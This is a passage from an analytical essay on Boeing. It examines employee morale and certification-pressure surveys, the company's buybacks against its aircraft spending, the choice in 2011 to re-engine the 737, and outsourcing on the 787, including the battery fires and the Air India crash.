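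Researchers and journalists recorded complaints about management in 2002, 2010 and 2015, in much the same words that employees used after 2019, so the complaints were not a product of hindsight. The crashes seem to have changed the subject of the complaints more than their tone. Before 2018, most critics talked about layoffs, outsourcing, low investment and the lost feeling of family. Exceptions included Gerald Eastman, a Boeing quality inspector who in 2002 reported fraud in inspections. He later gave internal documents to The Seattle Times, and Boeing fired him in 2008.

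### A ten-year survey of employees

Greenberg, Grunberg, Moore and Patricia Sikora surveyed workers in Boeing's airliner division four times between 1996 and 2006 and published the results in *Turbulence* (2010). They mailed questionnaires to about 5,000 people, randomly chosen from more than 80,000 employees in the Seattle region, and held about 60 interviews and 20 focus groups. Cascade PBS's *Survivor's guilt at Boeing* (2009) reported 3,500 participants, from senior managers to assembly workers. The questions covered attitudes to the job and the company, health, and work-family balance. Because the researchers began before the merger took effect, they had a baseline that does not depend on memory.

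Workers' satisfaction and commitment fell sharply after the merger, and their stress rose. Morale recovered from 2003, as Boeing launched the 787. Grunberg, Moore and colleagues (2008), in *The Changing Workplace and Its Effects*, followed 525 workers who answered all four surveys over ten years. By the last survey, most of their attitudes to the job and the company had returned to their original levels, although some effects on health and family life persisted. Workers who kept answering may have been more content than those who dropped out.

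Morale had recovered by 2006 even though Boeing had not given up its financial goals, which makes morale a doubtful measure of shareholder-value management. The company was in the middle of the heavy buybacks of 2004 to 2008, and McNerney had just become chief executive. Job security and pride in a new aircraft explain the change in morale better. The combined workforce shrank by about a third in the six years after the merger, according to the University of Puget Sound, where Grunberg and Moore worked. Grunberg thought that a careless attitude to layoffs had hurt morale much more than the Japanese production methods had. Management still had some part in this, because although Boeing had always dismissed workers in bad years, Grunberg said that layoffs had become part of its business strategy.

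The researchers also compared people who stayed at Boeing with people who left. After allowing for age and earlier health, they found more depression and higher blood pressure among those who stayed. Moore called this their most powerful evidence, but warned that cause and effect were hard to show, since the two groups may have differed in ways the survey missed. Some employees enjoyed the new Boeing and were glad to see the end of a culture they found paternalistic and lazy.

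The finding most relevant to safety is Greenberg and colleagues' conclusion that Boeing had developed a culture of fear and distrust in which employees kept vital information from managers. Some employees had warned early in the 787 program that Boeing was outsourcing too much of the work, but the culture silenced them. Boeing partly acknowledged the problem by hiring consultants to help staff who were reluctant to speak up. The fear probably persisted after morale recovered, since employees can be proud of a new aircraft and still be afraid to report a problem with it.

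For their second book, published in 2015, Grunberg and Moore interviewed three dozen current and retired workers. Employees who had joined after the merger nearly always rated the culture more highly than those who had joined before it. One worker said that profit was the company's first goal and saw nothing wrong with that. The company may have been better before the merger, or the earlier hires may have remembered it too favorably. In an extract in The Daily Herald, Grunberg and Moore admitted that the discontent did not seem to have hurt Boeing much, since orders were at a record and productivity was still rising. Investors who watched those figures would have had little warning of trouble.

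### Pressure on staff who approved aircraft

Boeing's own survey of November 2016 bears more directly on safety than evidence of low morale does. It covered the employees who did delegated certification for the FAA, and 39 percent said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to the House committee's report as quoted by The New Daily (2020). Bloomberg, summarizing an earlier Wall Street Journal article, put the figure at about one in three respondents and used the phrase "potential undue pressure". An employee who reported "potential" pressure might have meant a situation that could have become improper, without having given in to anyone.

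The survey took place four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, so hindsight could not have affected the answers. An individual gave Congress the results, which were not among the documents Boeing handed over. The FAA also took up the subject later, sending Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure, according to Claims Journal (2020).

The figure is high for people whose job is to be independent of their employer, but there is no matching survey from before the merger or from Airbus to compare it with. The employees worked on several types of airliner, not only the 737 MAX. They may have felt pressure over deadlines that any manufacturer would have set, and the percentage doesn't measure how often they changed an approval as a result.

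The survey is weak evidence about any one design. Suppose three of these employees reviewed a system, and each independently had a 39 percent chance of having felt undue pressure. The chance that at least one of them had felt it is 77 percent (1 − 0.61³ ≈ 0.77). Investigators would therefore expect to find pressure somewhere in the history of most systems, including those that work well. To connect the pressure with MCAS, they would need to know who reviewed it, what managers asked of those reviewers and whether the reviewers would otherwise have decided differently.

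### The expert panel's review

In 2020 Congress ordered an independent review of safety culture and delegated certification at Boeing. The panel included FAA officials and representatives of airlines, labor unions and other aerospace companies, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*. It began work before the door-plug blowout of January 2024, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*. In February 2024 the panel reported to the FAA that it had drawn on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews, and had met employees from six company sites.

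The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Employees, including some who did delegated certification work, doubted that they could use Boeing's reporting systems openly and without retaliation. Koenig (2024) reported that safety training and procedures also kept changing, which confused staff. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA agreed with all of them in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Boeing said that it had taken important steps but had more to do, and by 2026 its own staff surveys showed some improvement, according to its *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026).

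In Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), the panel thought that Boeing's reorganization of the management of its delegated certification staff had reduced the opportunities for interference, but managers could still punish these employees through their salaries and furlough rankings. Any employer has that kind of power, publicly traded or not. Pressure from shareholders may give managers more reason to use it, but it puts passengers at risk because certification is delegated to the company's own employees.

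The panel also found that Boeing gave too little weight to human factors, the study of how people use and misuse machines, and that pilots had too little say in aircraft design. Of all the findings in the surveys and reviews, these are the most closely related to MCAS, which relied on assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. But the panel was studying Boeing years after engineers had made those assumptions. It could identify a weakness that would make such a mistake more likely, but it couldn't tell whether that weakness had caused the mistake in MCAS.

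## What Boeing's accounts show about aircraft spending and buybacks

Boeing's executives said openly that they wanted better returns for investors. Critics argue that this goal changed the company's spending, and they most often cite its 2011 decision to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. They argue that money Boeing gave to shareholders could have paid for the new design.

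### The choice in 2011

Boeing's leaders had leaned toward a new aircraft. In June 2010 McNerney told investors that he most wanted to know when Boeing could finish one "that our customers will pay for". He said the choice between a new aircraft and new engines for the 737 depended partly on whether the new aircraft could be ready by 2020 (AIN's *Boeing 737 Re-engining Decision Hinges on Replacement Timing*, 2010). After Airbus launched the A320neo, he told another conference, "We're going to do a new airplane", then added that Boeing had not finished its evaluation (Cargo Facts' *Boeing will offer a new narrowbody*). In January 2011 Albaugh told employees it was "really hard to come up with a compelling business case" for new engines, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

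Airlines were ordering Airbus's A320neo before Boeing's board approved a re-engined 737. By the end of June 2011 Airbus had taken 640 orders that year, while Boeing had taken 138 by 12 July, according to Seattle Weekly (2011). In July, American Airlines ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, including 130 A320neos, and also agreed to take re-engined 737s that Boeing's board had not yet approved. By the time the board approved them in late August, Airbus had more than 1,200 orders for the A320neo (HeraldNet's *737* (2011)).

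McNerney explained the change of plan to investors on 27 July (Boeing, *Q2 2011 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2011). He said a re-engined 737 could enter service around the middle of the decade, and an all-new aircraft in 2019 or 2020. Boeing expected to need to build 50 or 60 of the new aircraft a month by the end of the decade, and had no clear answer on how to do so at an acceptable cost and risk. At the time it was building two 787s a month. Albaugh also cited production at a press conference about American's order, saying that the technology for a new aircraft existed but the production system was "not understood" (FlightGlobal). McNerney added on the call that Boeing had always meant to choose new engines if waiting put "meaningful market share at risk".

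Other estimates are fairly close to Aboulafia's $10 billion for a new aircraft and $3 billion for new engines. James Bell, Boeing's finance chief that year, estimated that a new family of aircraft would cost $10 billion to $12 billion, according to Aboulafia's *April 2024 Letter* (2024). A master's case study, *A Journey into Boeing’s Turbulent Route* (Azinheira, 2025), gives $2.5 billion for the 737 MAX.

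Boeing would have struggled to add $10 billion or more to its commitments that summer. It had $8.8 billion in cash and securities, but the late and over-budget 787 had tied up $16.2 billion in unfinished aircraft, tooling and advances to suppliers, $1.7 billion of it in the previous three months. Steven Udvar-Házy, whose company Air Lease buys aircraft and leases them to airlines, had urged Boeing to build a new aircraft and called the re-engining "sort of a band aid solution". But AirInsight, an aviation consultancy, reported in August 2011 that he also thought the cash drain from the 787 and the 747-8, a new version of the 747 jumbo jet, would have made a commitment of $10 billion or $12 billion "very difficult". His judgment carries some weight because he wanted Boeing to build the new aircraft.

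A manufacturer spreads the cost of a new aircraft over several years. A new design costing $12 billion would have cost Boeing $1.5 billion a year over the eight years to 2019. The 737 MAX cost about $500 million a year if Boeing spent $3 billion over six years. The new design would therefore have cost roughly $1 billion a year more, which would have been a serious burden for Boeing in 2011 but a small one a few years later.

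### Where the cash went

Boeing's operating cash flow rose almost fourfold between 2011 and 2018. Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in after paying for staff, suppliers and research, but before buying factories and equipment or paying shareholders.

| Year | Buybacks | Other figures and events |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | None | Operating cash flow $4.0 billion; mid-year forecasts of $3.7–3.9 billion for research and about $2.0 billion for capital spending |
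| 2012 | None | Shareholders receive 19 percent of operating cash flow |
| 2013 | $2.8 billion | First buybacks since Boeing stopped them in 2009 |
| 2014 | $6.0 billion | Payouts begin to draw on airlines' deposits as well as profits |
| 2015 | $6.8 billion | Operating cash flow about $9.4 billion; dividends about $2.5 billion |
| 2016 | $7.0 billion | Operating cash flow $10.5 billion; dividends $2.8 billion |
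| 2017 | $9.2 billion | FAA certifies the 737 MAX in March |
| 2018 | $9.0 billion | Operating cash flow $15.3 billion; capital spending $1.7 billion; dividends $3.6–3.9 billion |
| 2019 | $2.7 billion | Operating cash flow −$2.4 billion; capital spending $1.8 billion; dividends $4.6 billion; debt $27.3 billion at year-end |

The buyback figures up to 2018 come from Lazonick and Sakinç's article in The American Prospect, which is based on Boeing's filings. Boeing's *2016 Annual Report* gives the same $7.0 billion for 2016. The 2019 payouts come from Barchart's financial data page *Boeing Company (BA)*. The cash flow and capital spending figures for 2018 and 2019 come from Boeing. Aboulafia's *April 2019 Letter* gives the 2012 percentage and the total payouts used to calculate the 2015 and 2018 dividends. The 2018 dividend is a range because the letter gives that year's total payout as $12.6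 billion and as 84 percent of operating cash flow, but $12.6 billion is 82 percent.

Critics often cite the House committee for the totals of $43.1 billion in buybacks and $17.4 billion in dividends between 2013 and 2019. The committee took both figures from Lazonick and Sakinç, so its report doesn't independently confirm them. The buyback total matches the yearly figures for 2013 to 2018, which come to $40.8 billion, plus the $2.3 billion Boeing spent in the first three months of 2019. Catchpole's slightly higher total of $43.4 billion runs to the end of that year. Dividends for 2015, 2016 and 2018 come to about $9 billion, which leaves a plausible $8 billion or so for the other years.

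The committee was less accurate about when the payouts happened. It said Boeing made them during the design, development and certification of the 737 MAX. But the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and by the end of 2016 Boeing had spent $22.6 billion on buybacks, only a little over half the total.

Lazonick's count for the longer period from 1998 to 2018, cited by INET, is $61 billion in buybacks and $29.3 billion in dividends. The buyback total also matches the figures for shorter periods. Azinheira gives over $9 billion for Condit's years as chief executive, and Lazonick and Sakinç give $11 billion for 2004 to 2008. Adding the $40.8 billion from 2013 to 2018 makes about $61 billion, so two-thirds of the buybacks came in the last six of those 21 years.

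Common Dreams' *Did Stock Buybacks Knock the Bolts Out of Boeing?* reports that shareholders received 121 percent of Boeing's profits over the whole period. Boeing could pay out more than it earned partly because airlines pay deposits years before they receive their aircraft. A deposit adds to Boeing's cash immediately but counts toward its profit only after delivery.

### What Boeing spent on aircraft

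Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $43.4 billion on buybacks and $15.7 billion on research and development for airliners, by Catchpole's count. These totals do not establish that Boeing cut research. Catchpole puts average research spending at $2.47 billion a year. From 1999 to 2023 the airliner division spent $50.3 billion, or about $2 billion a year, according to Aboulafia. Boeing was spending more than this long-run average in the buyback years, at least before adjusting for inflation.

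Most of the airliner projects in Boeing's 2016 report were new versions of existing aircraft, including the 737 MAX, the 787-10 and the 777X. The company was still investing in plant, and opened new factories for the 777X that year. But its capital spending in 2018 was lower than it had expected to spend in 2011, when it had about a quarter as much cash flow. The accounts suggest that Boeing kept aircraft spending fairly steady and gave shareholders most of the growth in its cash.

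These payouts left less money for an emergency. In the last quarter of 2019, with the 737 MAX grounded, Boeing lost $2.2 billion in cash from its operations but still paid $1.2 billion in dividends. Its debt rose from $24.7 billion to $27.3 billion in those three months, according to Boeing (2020).

### The arithmetic of a buyback

If a company retires a fraction f of its shares and its profit stays the same, earnings per share rise by f / (1 − f). Retiring 25 percent of the shares therefore raises earnings per share by a third (0.25 / 0.75).

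A buyback can raise earnings per share without making shareholders richer. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion, including $250 million in idle cash. It has 100 million shares worth $10 each and earns $60 million a year. If it spends the idle cash on 25 million of its own shares, the other 75 million shares represent a company worth $750 million, so each is still worth $10. Earnings per share rise by a third, from 60 cents to 80 cents, which benefits an executive whose bonus depends on that number.

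The share price may rise anyway, for example if investors had feared that managers would waste the cash. Lazonick and Sakinç go further, saying that Boeing used buybacks to manipulate its share price under a 1982 Securities and Exchange Commission rule that protects companies from charges of manipulation. But Boeing's share price on 1 March 2019 was 6.7 times its level at the start of 2013. Retiring a quarter of the shares would explain a price 1.33 times as high, if investors paid the same for each dollar of earnings. The remaining fivefold increase must have come mostly from higher profits and investors' expectations for Boeing's aircraft, above all the 737 MAX.

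Buybacks also retire fewer shares per dollar as the share price rises. In 2016 Boeing paid $7 billion for 55 million shares, or about $127 each. Between February 2018 and January 2020 it spent more than $7 billion, but its share count fell only from 588 million to 563 million (Boeing's *Form 10-K* (2020)). That 4.3 percent drop was enough to raise earnings per share by 4.5 percent.

### What the $7 billion was

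Many accounts of the 737 MAX mention $7 billion but differ on what it would have bought. In the original article, Lazonick and Sakinç wrote that a new aircraft would have cost an estimated $7 billion more than putting new engines on the 737, a difference that matches Aboulafia's estimates. They also wrote, correctly, that Boeing had spent an average of about $7 billion a year on buybacks since 2013.

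Some later versions give $7 billion as the full price of a redesign. Common Dreams keeps the original meaning but says Boeing spent that much on buybacks each year, when the annual amount ranged from $2.8 billion to $9.2 billion in the full years before the second crash. Jacobin's *Boeing’s Profit Seeking Puts Passengers in Danger* (2024) compares the buybacks with the projected cost of "safety upgrades", but the $7 billion would have paid for another aircraft. Fixing the flaw in the 737 MAX would probably have cost far less.

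### Whether payouts prevented a new aircraft

One objection is that Boeing chose new engines during a pause in its buybacks, two years before the large ones began. Lazonick and Sakinç base their reply on the $11 billion Boeing spent on buybacks from 2004 to 2008, along with $4.8 billion in dividends. During those years, Boeing was studying a replacement for the 737 under Project Yellowstone, which began in 2005. If Boeing had kept the $11 billion, it might have had about $20 billion in cash in July 2011. That would have resolved Udvar-Házy's doubts about money, but Boeing would still not have known how to build 50 aircraft a month, and American would still have had to wait until 2019 or 2020 for a replacement.

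A second objection is that Boeing soon had plenty of cash. The $40.8 billion it spent on buybacks from 2013 to 2018 was nearly six times the extra cost of a new design, so it could have paid for the aircraft and still bought back many shares. In 2016 Boeing committed to giving shareholders all its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending. Scott Hamilton, an aerospace consultant whom Catchpole quotes, made the same point in criticizing this commitment, saying that half of that cash could have funded an entire aircraft program.

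However, Boeing had some of this cash only because it chose to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It had more than 2,500 orders for the 737 MAX by the end of 2012, and down payments on them helped to fund the buybacks. With a new design, Boeing would have had higher costs and probably fewer deposits in those years, so critics can't assume that all $40.8 billion would have been available to spend.

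This argument is part of a general dispute about buybacks. Defenders of buybacks point out that shareholders can invest the money in other companies. A company with a good project can fund it by keeping its cash, borrowing or selling new shares. Mature companies often run short of good projects, so high payouts and low investment can occur together without one causing the other. Defenders also say that critics should subtract the money companies raise by selling shares from the money they pay out. This makes little difference at Boeing, which has raised only $911 million (in 2018 dollars) from public share issues since its listing in 1934.

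Lazonick and Sakinç use that number for a different argument, that shareholders have contributed far less to Boeing than taxpayers and employees have, and so have a weak claim to most of its cash. They want regulators to withdraw the 1982 rule and workers' representatives to fill a third of the seats on company boards. This is mainly an argument about who deserves the money, and it could be right even if the payouts had no effect on Boeing's aircraft.

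Proponents have a better argument that does not depend on Boeing running out of cash. A company may reject an aircraft it can easily afford because it demands too high a return. For example, an aircraft might cost $1.25 billion a year for eight years and then bring in $2.5 billion a year for 20 years. If the company requires a return of 8 percent, the future income is worth $13.3 billion today and the costs $7.2 billion, so it goes ahead. At 15 percent, the income is worth $5.1 billion and the costs $5.6 billion, so it rejects the same aircraft.

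Boeing's targets did become more demanding. After a weak 1998, according to Azinheira, the board wanted the double-digit margins Stonecipher had called for and began to track return on net assets, which is profit divided by the assets used to earn it. A new aircraft lowers that ratio for years, because the company must buy tools and factories long before it earns anything from them. In 2016 Muilenburg promised to double profit margins to the mid-teens, and each year Boeing put off a decision on a new mid-sized airliner. "Wall Street does not want to hear about new clean-sheet planes," the analyst Ken Herbert told Catchpole. When Calhoun said in November 2022 that Boeing would introduce no new aircraft until the mid-2030s, analysts were pleased and the share price jumped, according to Leeham News' *Excerpt* from a book on Boeing.

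Most of this evidence dates from 2016 or later. It is good evidence that the pursuit of high returns discouraged new aircraft in those years, but weaker evidence that it did so in 2011. The same executives, with the same shareholders, favored a new aircraft in January 2011 and new engines for the 737 in July. The main change in between was the loss of orders to Airbus. Aboulafia thinks there was no business case for a new design and that the 737 MAX was the right product, but he had recommended it at the time, so he was also defending his own advice. Airbus, which paid its shareholders far less, had also chosen new engines over a new aircraft.

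### Priorities and safety

Boeing's accounts are good evidence of how it ranked the uses of its spare cash. It paid shareholders 19 percent of its operating cash flow in 2012, 99 percent in 2015 and 93 percent in 2016. On 17 December 2018, seven weeks after the Lion Air crash, the board raised the dividend by 20 percent and authorized another $20 billion in buybacks. Boeing did not suspend buybacks until April 2019, after the second crash. The December decision is evidence of how the directors planned to use the money, but it does not show what they knew about MCAS, since they may still have believed the aircraft was sound.

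Safety is much harder to judge from these figures. Boeing's research total combines spending on design, testing and certification for every airliner, and a company can spend heavily on an aircraft while neglecting the analysis of one system. The hidden cuts in Stein's model would not appear in an annual report either.

The flaw in MCAS may also have been so cheap to avoid that a shortage of money does not explain it. Aboulafia sees no significant difference in cost between a sound system and the one Boeing built. He considers the research budget for the 737 MAX "quite adequate" and six years a generous schedule for a new version of an old aircraft. He instead blames the company's culture, and argues that in the years when payouts soared, managers without engineering backgrounds cut benefits, pushed engineers aside and made it dangerous to bring bad news. If he is right, shareholder-value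 management could still have contributed to the crashes, but through how managers treated engineers rather than the size of the budget.

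## The 787 as a case study of outsourcing

Boeing began to track return on net assets after 1998, and a few years later it planned the 787 in a way that suited this measure. Suppliers designed and built large sections of the aircraft and paid much of the development cost, while Boeing concentrated on joining the sections. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries made the wings in Japan, and Vought made the rear fuselage in South Carolina. Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, thought Boeing wanted to turn its factory near Seattle into "a mere assembly plant".

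In 2004, Destefani's *A Look at Boeing's Outsourcing Strategy* reported a Boeing supply manager's estimate that outside companies already provided 65 to 70 percent of the content of a given aircraft. The 787 differed from earlier aircraft in how much of the design and financing Boeing handed over to suppliers. Boeing also had reasons for this that had little to do with return on net assets. Partners who invested their own money would carry part of the risk, and Japanese airlines were more likely to buy an aircraft that Japanese companies had helped to build.

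### How selling factories raises the ratio

Suppose a manufacturer sells half its factories to a supplier for $500 million, gives the cash to its shareholders, and then buys from the supplier the parts it used to make itself. The parts now cost more, so the manufacturer's total costs rise by $70 million a year.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $2,000 million | $2,000 million |
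| Annual costs | $1,800 million | $1,870 million |
| Annual profit | $200 million | $130 million |
| Net assets | $1,000 million | $500 million |
| Return on net assets | 20 percent | 26 percent |

The ratio improves because profit fell by 35 percent while assets fell by 50 percent. But the shareholders are worse off. If they can earn 8 percent elsewhere, their $500 million brings in $40 million a year, but they gave up $70 million a year in profit to get it.

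The factories were earning 14 percent ($70 million on $500 million). Selling them raises the ratio because the company's average is 20 percent. It also loses money, since shareholders can get only 8 percent elsewhere. A manager whose bonus depends on the ratio therefore has a reason to sell any factory that earns between 8 and 20 percent. If costs had risen by only $30 million, the sale would have made money and the ratio would still have risen, so investors cannot tell from a rising ratio whether outsourcing made money.

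### An engineer's warning in 2001

In February 2001, a month before Boeing announced that it would leave Seattle, Hart-Smith, an engineer in its research unit, presented a paper against this kind of outsourcing at a company symposium. *Out-sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001) drew on the history of Douglas Aircraft, the airliner business that Boeing had acquired with McDonnell Douglas. Suppliers had built much of the Douglas DC-10, and Hart-Smith wrote that they made all the profit on it while Douglas absorbed all the cost overruns. When the company later planned the very large MD-12, almost all the potential suppliers said they would rather be ordinary subcontractors than partners who shared the risk.

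Hart-Smith also explained why a company might not notice that outsourcing was costing it money. After outsourcing a part, the company has to write a more exact specification, transport the part, send inspectors to the supplier and rework whatever doesn't fit. Its accountants record these costs as overhead on the work that remains in-house. That work then looks more expensive than it is, which gives managers a reason to outsource more of it.

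A particular worry was that the sections would not fit together. Every drawing allows small errors in size, called tolerances, and suppliers can use up the whole allowance before the sections reach final assembly. The manufacturer then pays much more to make the sections fit, even if each supplier has kept its own costs down.

Hart-Smith considered return on net assets a worthy goal but usually a meaningless measure of performance. It could be reliable only if it included the suppliers' assets and profits as well as the manufacturer's. He accepted some outsourcing, since aircraft manufacturers had to buy engines, electronics and other systems, and a supplier with better machines might make more accurate parts. But he wanted Boeing to keep enough of the structural work to earn the money for new aircraft.

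The paper also predicted that Boeing would have to buy out partners who could not do the work. The engineers and managers who first heard it as a lecture received it well, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). Albaugh, who took over the airliner division in 2009, later called it "pretty prescient", according to *more on boeings 787 design process* (2013). "We went too much with outsourcing," he said in an interview that Daily Kos quoted. Albaugh was running the defense business when the 787 began, so he was criticizing other executives' decision.

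Daily Kos held two executives most responsible for that decision, Stonecipher and Alan Mulally, who then ran the airliner division. Mulally was an engineer who had spent his career at Boeing. Hart-Smith, who opposed the policy, worked in Long Beach, where Douglas had built its airliners. The 787 is therefore a poor example of McDonnell Douglas accountants overruling Boeing engineers, although it may still be a good example of a financial measure leading a company to make bad decisions.

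### Three years late

Boeing unveiled the first 787 in July 2007, but the aircraft was largely an empty shell. Suppliers had sent sections without much of the wiring and equipment they should have installed, and some sections did not fit together. The industry was also short of fasteners, the bolts and similar parts that hold an aircraft's structure together, so workers used temporary ones and later had to replace them. Boeing had promised the first delivery for May 2008 but made it in September 2011.

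A new aircraft is easily delayed because it cannot be completed without every section. If ten suppliers each have a 90 percent chance of finishing on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all ten finish on time is only about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). The same arithmetic applies to ten departments of one company, but the company can move staff to the department that is behind.

Risk-sharing contracts may have made the delays worse. A reader commenting on *Does Boeing Have an Outsourcing Problem?* (2013), a management blog post, argued that each supplier could neglect its own part because the others bore most of the cost of its failures. Some smaller suppliers then ran out of money while they waited for late payments, and Boeing had to buy them. The commenter added that a badly managed in-house program could have failed similarly. Boeing did buy Vought's South Carolina factory in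 2009, much as Hart-Smith had predicted.

Boeing and its shareholders bore most of the $25 billion overrun, which was a factor in the 2011 decision to put new engines on the 737. The overrun is therefore evidence of bad judgment, and perhaps of myopia, but not of harm to others. It is not in itself evidence of danger either, because an unfinished aircraft carries no passengers, though a late program can lead managers to rush safety work.

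### The battery fires of 2013

The 787's most serious danger came from its batteries. On 7 January 2013, minutes after 183 passengers left a Japan Airlines 787 in Boston, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin. A mechanic found flames at the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. A firefighter suffered minor injuries. Nine days later, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. Regulators then grounded the 787 worldwide.

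The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells. The cell overheated, and the heat spread to the others. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) blamed Boeing for not requiring a design that could withstand such a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing the omission. According to FlightGlobal, Japan's investigators concluded that the second failure had very likely also begun with heat inside one cell, but they could not identify a specific cause.

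Boeing hired Thales, a French company, to design the 787's electrical subsystem, and Thales hired GS Yuasa, a Japanese manufacturer, to design and make the battery. In 2006 GS Yuasa drove a nail into one cell of a test battery to cause a short circuit. That cell released smoke but its neighbors did not, so the three companies concluded that a short circuit would not spread.

They relied too heavily on one test. GS Yuasa had run it on an early version of the battery, without heating the battery to its maximum operating temperature or reproducing the way Boeing installed it in the aircraft. After the fires, Japan's investigators tried a nail test on three batteries. The failure spread in the two that were connected electrically as on a 787, but not in the third.

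Boeing had also predicted that a cell would release gas or smoke about once in 10 million flight hours. The estimate started from data on more than 14,000 cells in similar industrial batteries, none of which had failed in this way. But the NTSB found no record that anyone had compared conditions in industry with those on an aircraft. The whole 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. At the predicted rate, Boeing should have expected about 0.005 failures in that time, and the chance of two or more was roughly 1 in 74,000, so the prediction was almost certainly wrong.

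Layers of suppliers contributed to the problem. At GS Yuasa's factory, investigators found that welding produced debris that could cause short circuits, and that inspections could not reliably detect defects. The NTSB faulted the FAA's oversight of Boeing, Boeing's oversight of Thales, and Thales's oversight of GS Yuasa. However, Boeing would almost certainly have bought batteries from a specialist under any strategy, and Hart-Smith had accepted that manufacturers must buy such systems. Boeing was responsible for the missing safety requirement, and Boeing employees certifying on the FAA's behalf had reviewed the analysis without catching the mistake. The NTSB did not mention costs or deadlines in its statement of the cause.

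Boeing enclosed the redesigned battery in a steel case with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft, and the FAA let the 787 fly again in April 2013. Nobody died, but Boeing's own safety analysis had classified a battery fire as catastrophic.

### South Carolina and the gaps in the fuselage

In 2009 Boeing chose South Carolina for a second 787 assembly line, next to the factory it had bought from Vought. The site was far from Boeing's unionized workforce near Seattle, and since 2021 Boeing has assembled all its 787s there. Boeing had moved work out of the company in 2005, when it sold its factory in Wichita, Kansas. That factory became the supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and Boeing bought it back two decades later.

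In August 2020 Boeing took eight 787s out of service because two manufacturing faults at a fuselage joint together left it below the company's design standard. Some of the shims, the thin pieces that fill small gaps between sections, were the wrong size, and some of the inner surfaces were not smooth enough. Boeing then found more gaps elsewhere and stopped deliveries from late 2020 to March 2021 and again from May 2021 to August 2022.

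These faults resemble the tolerance problem that Hart-Smith described, but they appeared after Boeing had taken over the rear-fuselage factory, so owning the factory wasn't enough to prevent them. The evidence on how dangerous they were is also mixed. The FAA said in 2021 that one newly discovered fault posed no immediate threat to flight safety, but in February 2022 it stopped letting Boeing's employees approve each new 787 for flight and resumed doing so itself.

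Boeing employees have made more serious claims. John Barnett, a former quality manager in South Carolina, said that workers had left sharp metal shavings near wiring and had lost track of defective parts. An FAA review in 2017 upheld part of this, finding at least 53 such parts missing. In April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that workers had forced sections together, and that the resulting stress could make the fuselage fail early. Boeing replied that tests covering far more flights than an aircraft makes in its lifetime had found no fatigue. The FAA investigated but did not ground the aircraft. One reason to give Barnett's complaint more weight than Salehpour's for now is that an inspector can confirm a missing part more easily than a weakness that may take decades to appear.

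### The Air India crash

The 787 flew with airlines for more than 13 years without a fatal crash. On 12 June 2025, an Air India 787 crashed just after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025) is the latest official investigation report India has published. About three seconds after liftoff, the two engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, and the engines lost power. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. The switches returned to "run" 10 and 14 seconds after the first switch moved, too late for the engines to recover.

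The investigators did not determine why the switches moved. They noted that the FAA had advised airlines in 2018 to check the locking feature on similar switches, after 737 operators found it disengaged, and that Air India had not made this optional check. They recommended no action for operators or manufacturers of the 787-8. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) stressed that the report contained no conclusion. *Air India Crash* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government told Parliament that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the locking mechanism, though they were still examining the thrust control module. The final report was still not public on 18 November 2026, when the government asked India's Supreme Court for two or three more weeks, according to Mohanty's *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages* (2026).

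The crash is therefore not evidence for or against outsourcing. Even if the final report identifies a defective part, critics would still have to link the defect to how Boeing chose and supervised its suppliers.

### New technology and normal practice

Boeing would probably have had trouble with the 787 even if it had built the whole aircraft itself. The fuselage and wings are mostly carbon fiber, which Boeing had never used on this scale, and electricity powers systems that older airliners run on compressed air from the engines. In 2009 Boeing delayed the first flight by months to strengthen the joint between the wings and the body. Investigators of the battery failures mostly blamed untested assumptions about new technology, which an in-house team could have made too.

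Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared outsourcing at Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing, and found results ranging from great success to severe delays and loss of quality. Embraer had pioneered the practice, so outsourcing alone doesn't explain Boeing's failure. Airbus also had a long delay with the A380, partly because its German and French sites used incompatible design software. A better criticism of Boeing is that it gave suppliers more design work than they could handle and supervised them too little while also introducing new materials and a new electrical system.

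Boeing changed all of this at once, so it is impossible to tell from the 787 how much of the delay came from outsourcing. The program does show that a plan meant to save money and assets can cost a manufacturer far more than it saves, and that someone inside the company could see the risk beforehand. Hart-Smith's warning is especially useful evidence because he gave it without hindsight, though people tend to remember the warnings that came true.

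One aircraft program is even less informative about the risk to passengers, because fatal crashes are rare. Suppose a well-managed program would have led to one fatal crash on average by now, and outsourcing had doubled that to two. The chance of seeing no more than one crash would be 74 percent for the well-managed program and 41 percent for the outsourced one, so the 787's record is compatible with either.

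## What the investigations of the 737 MAX crashes found

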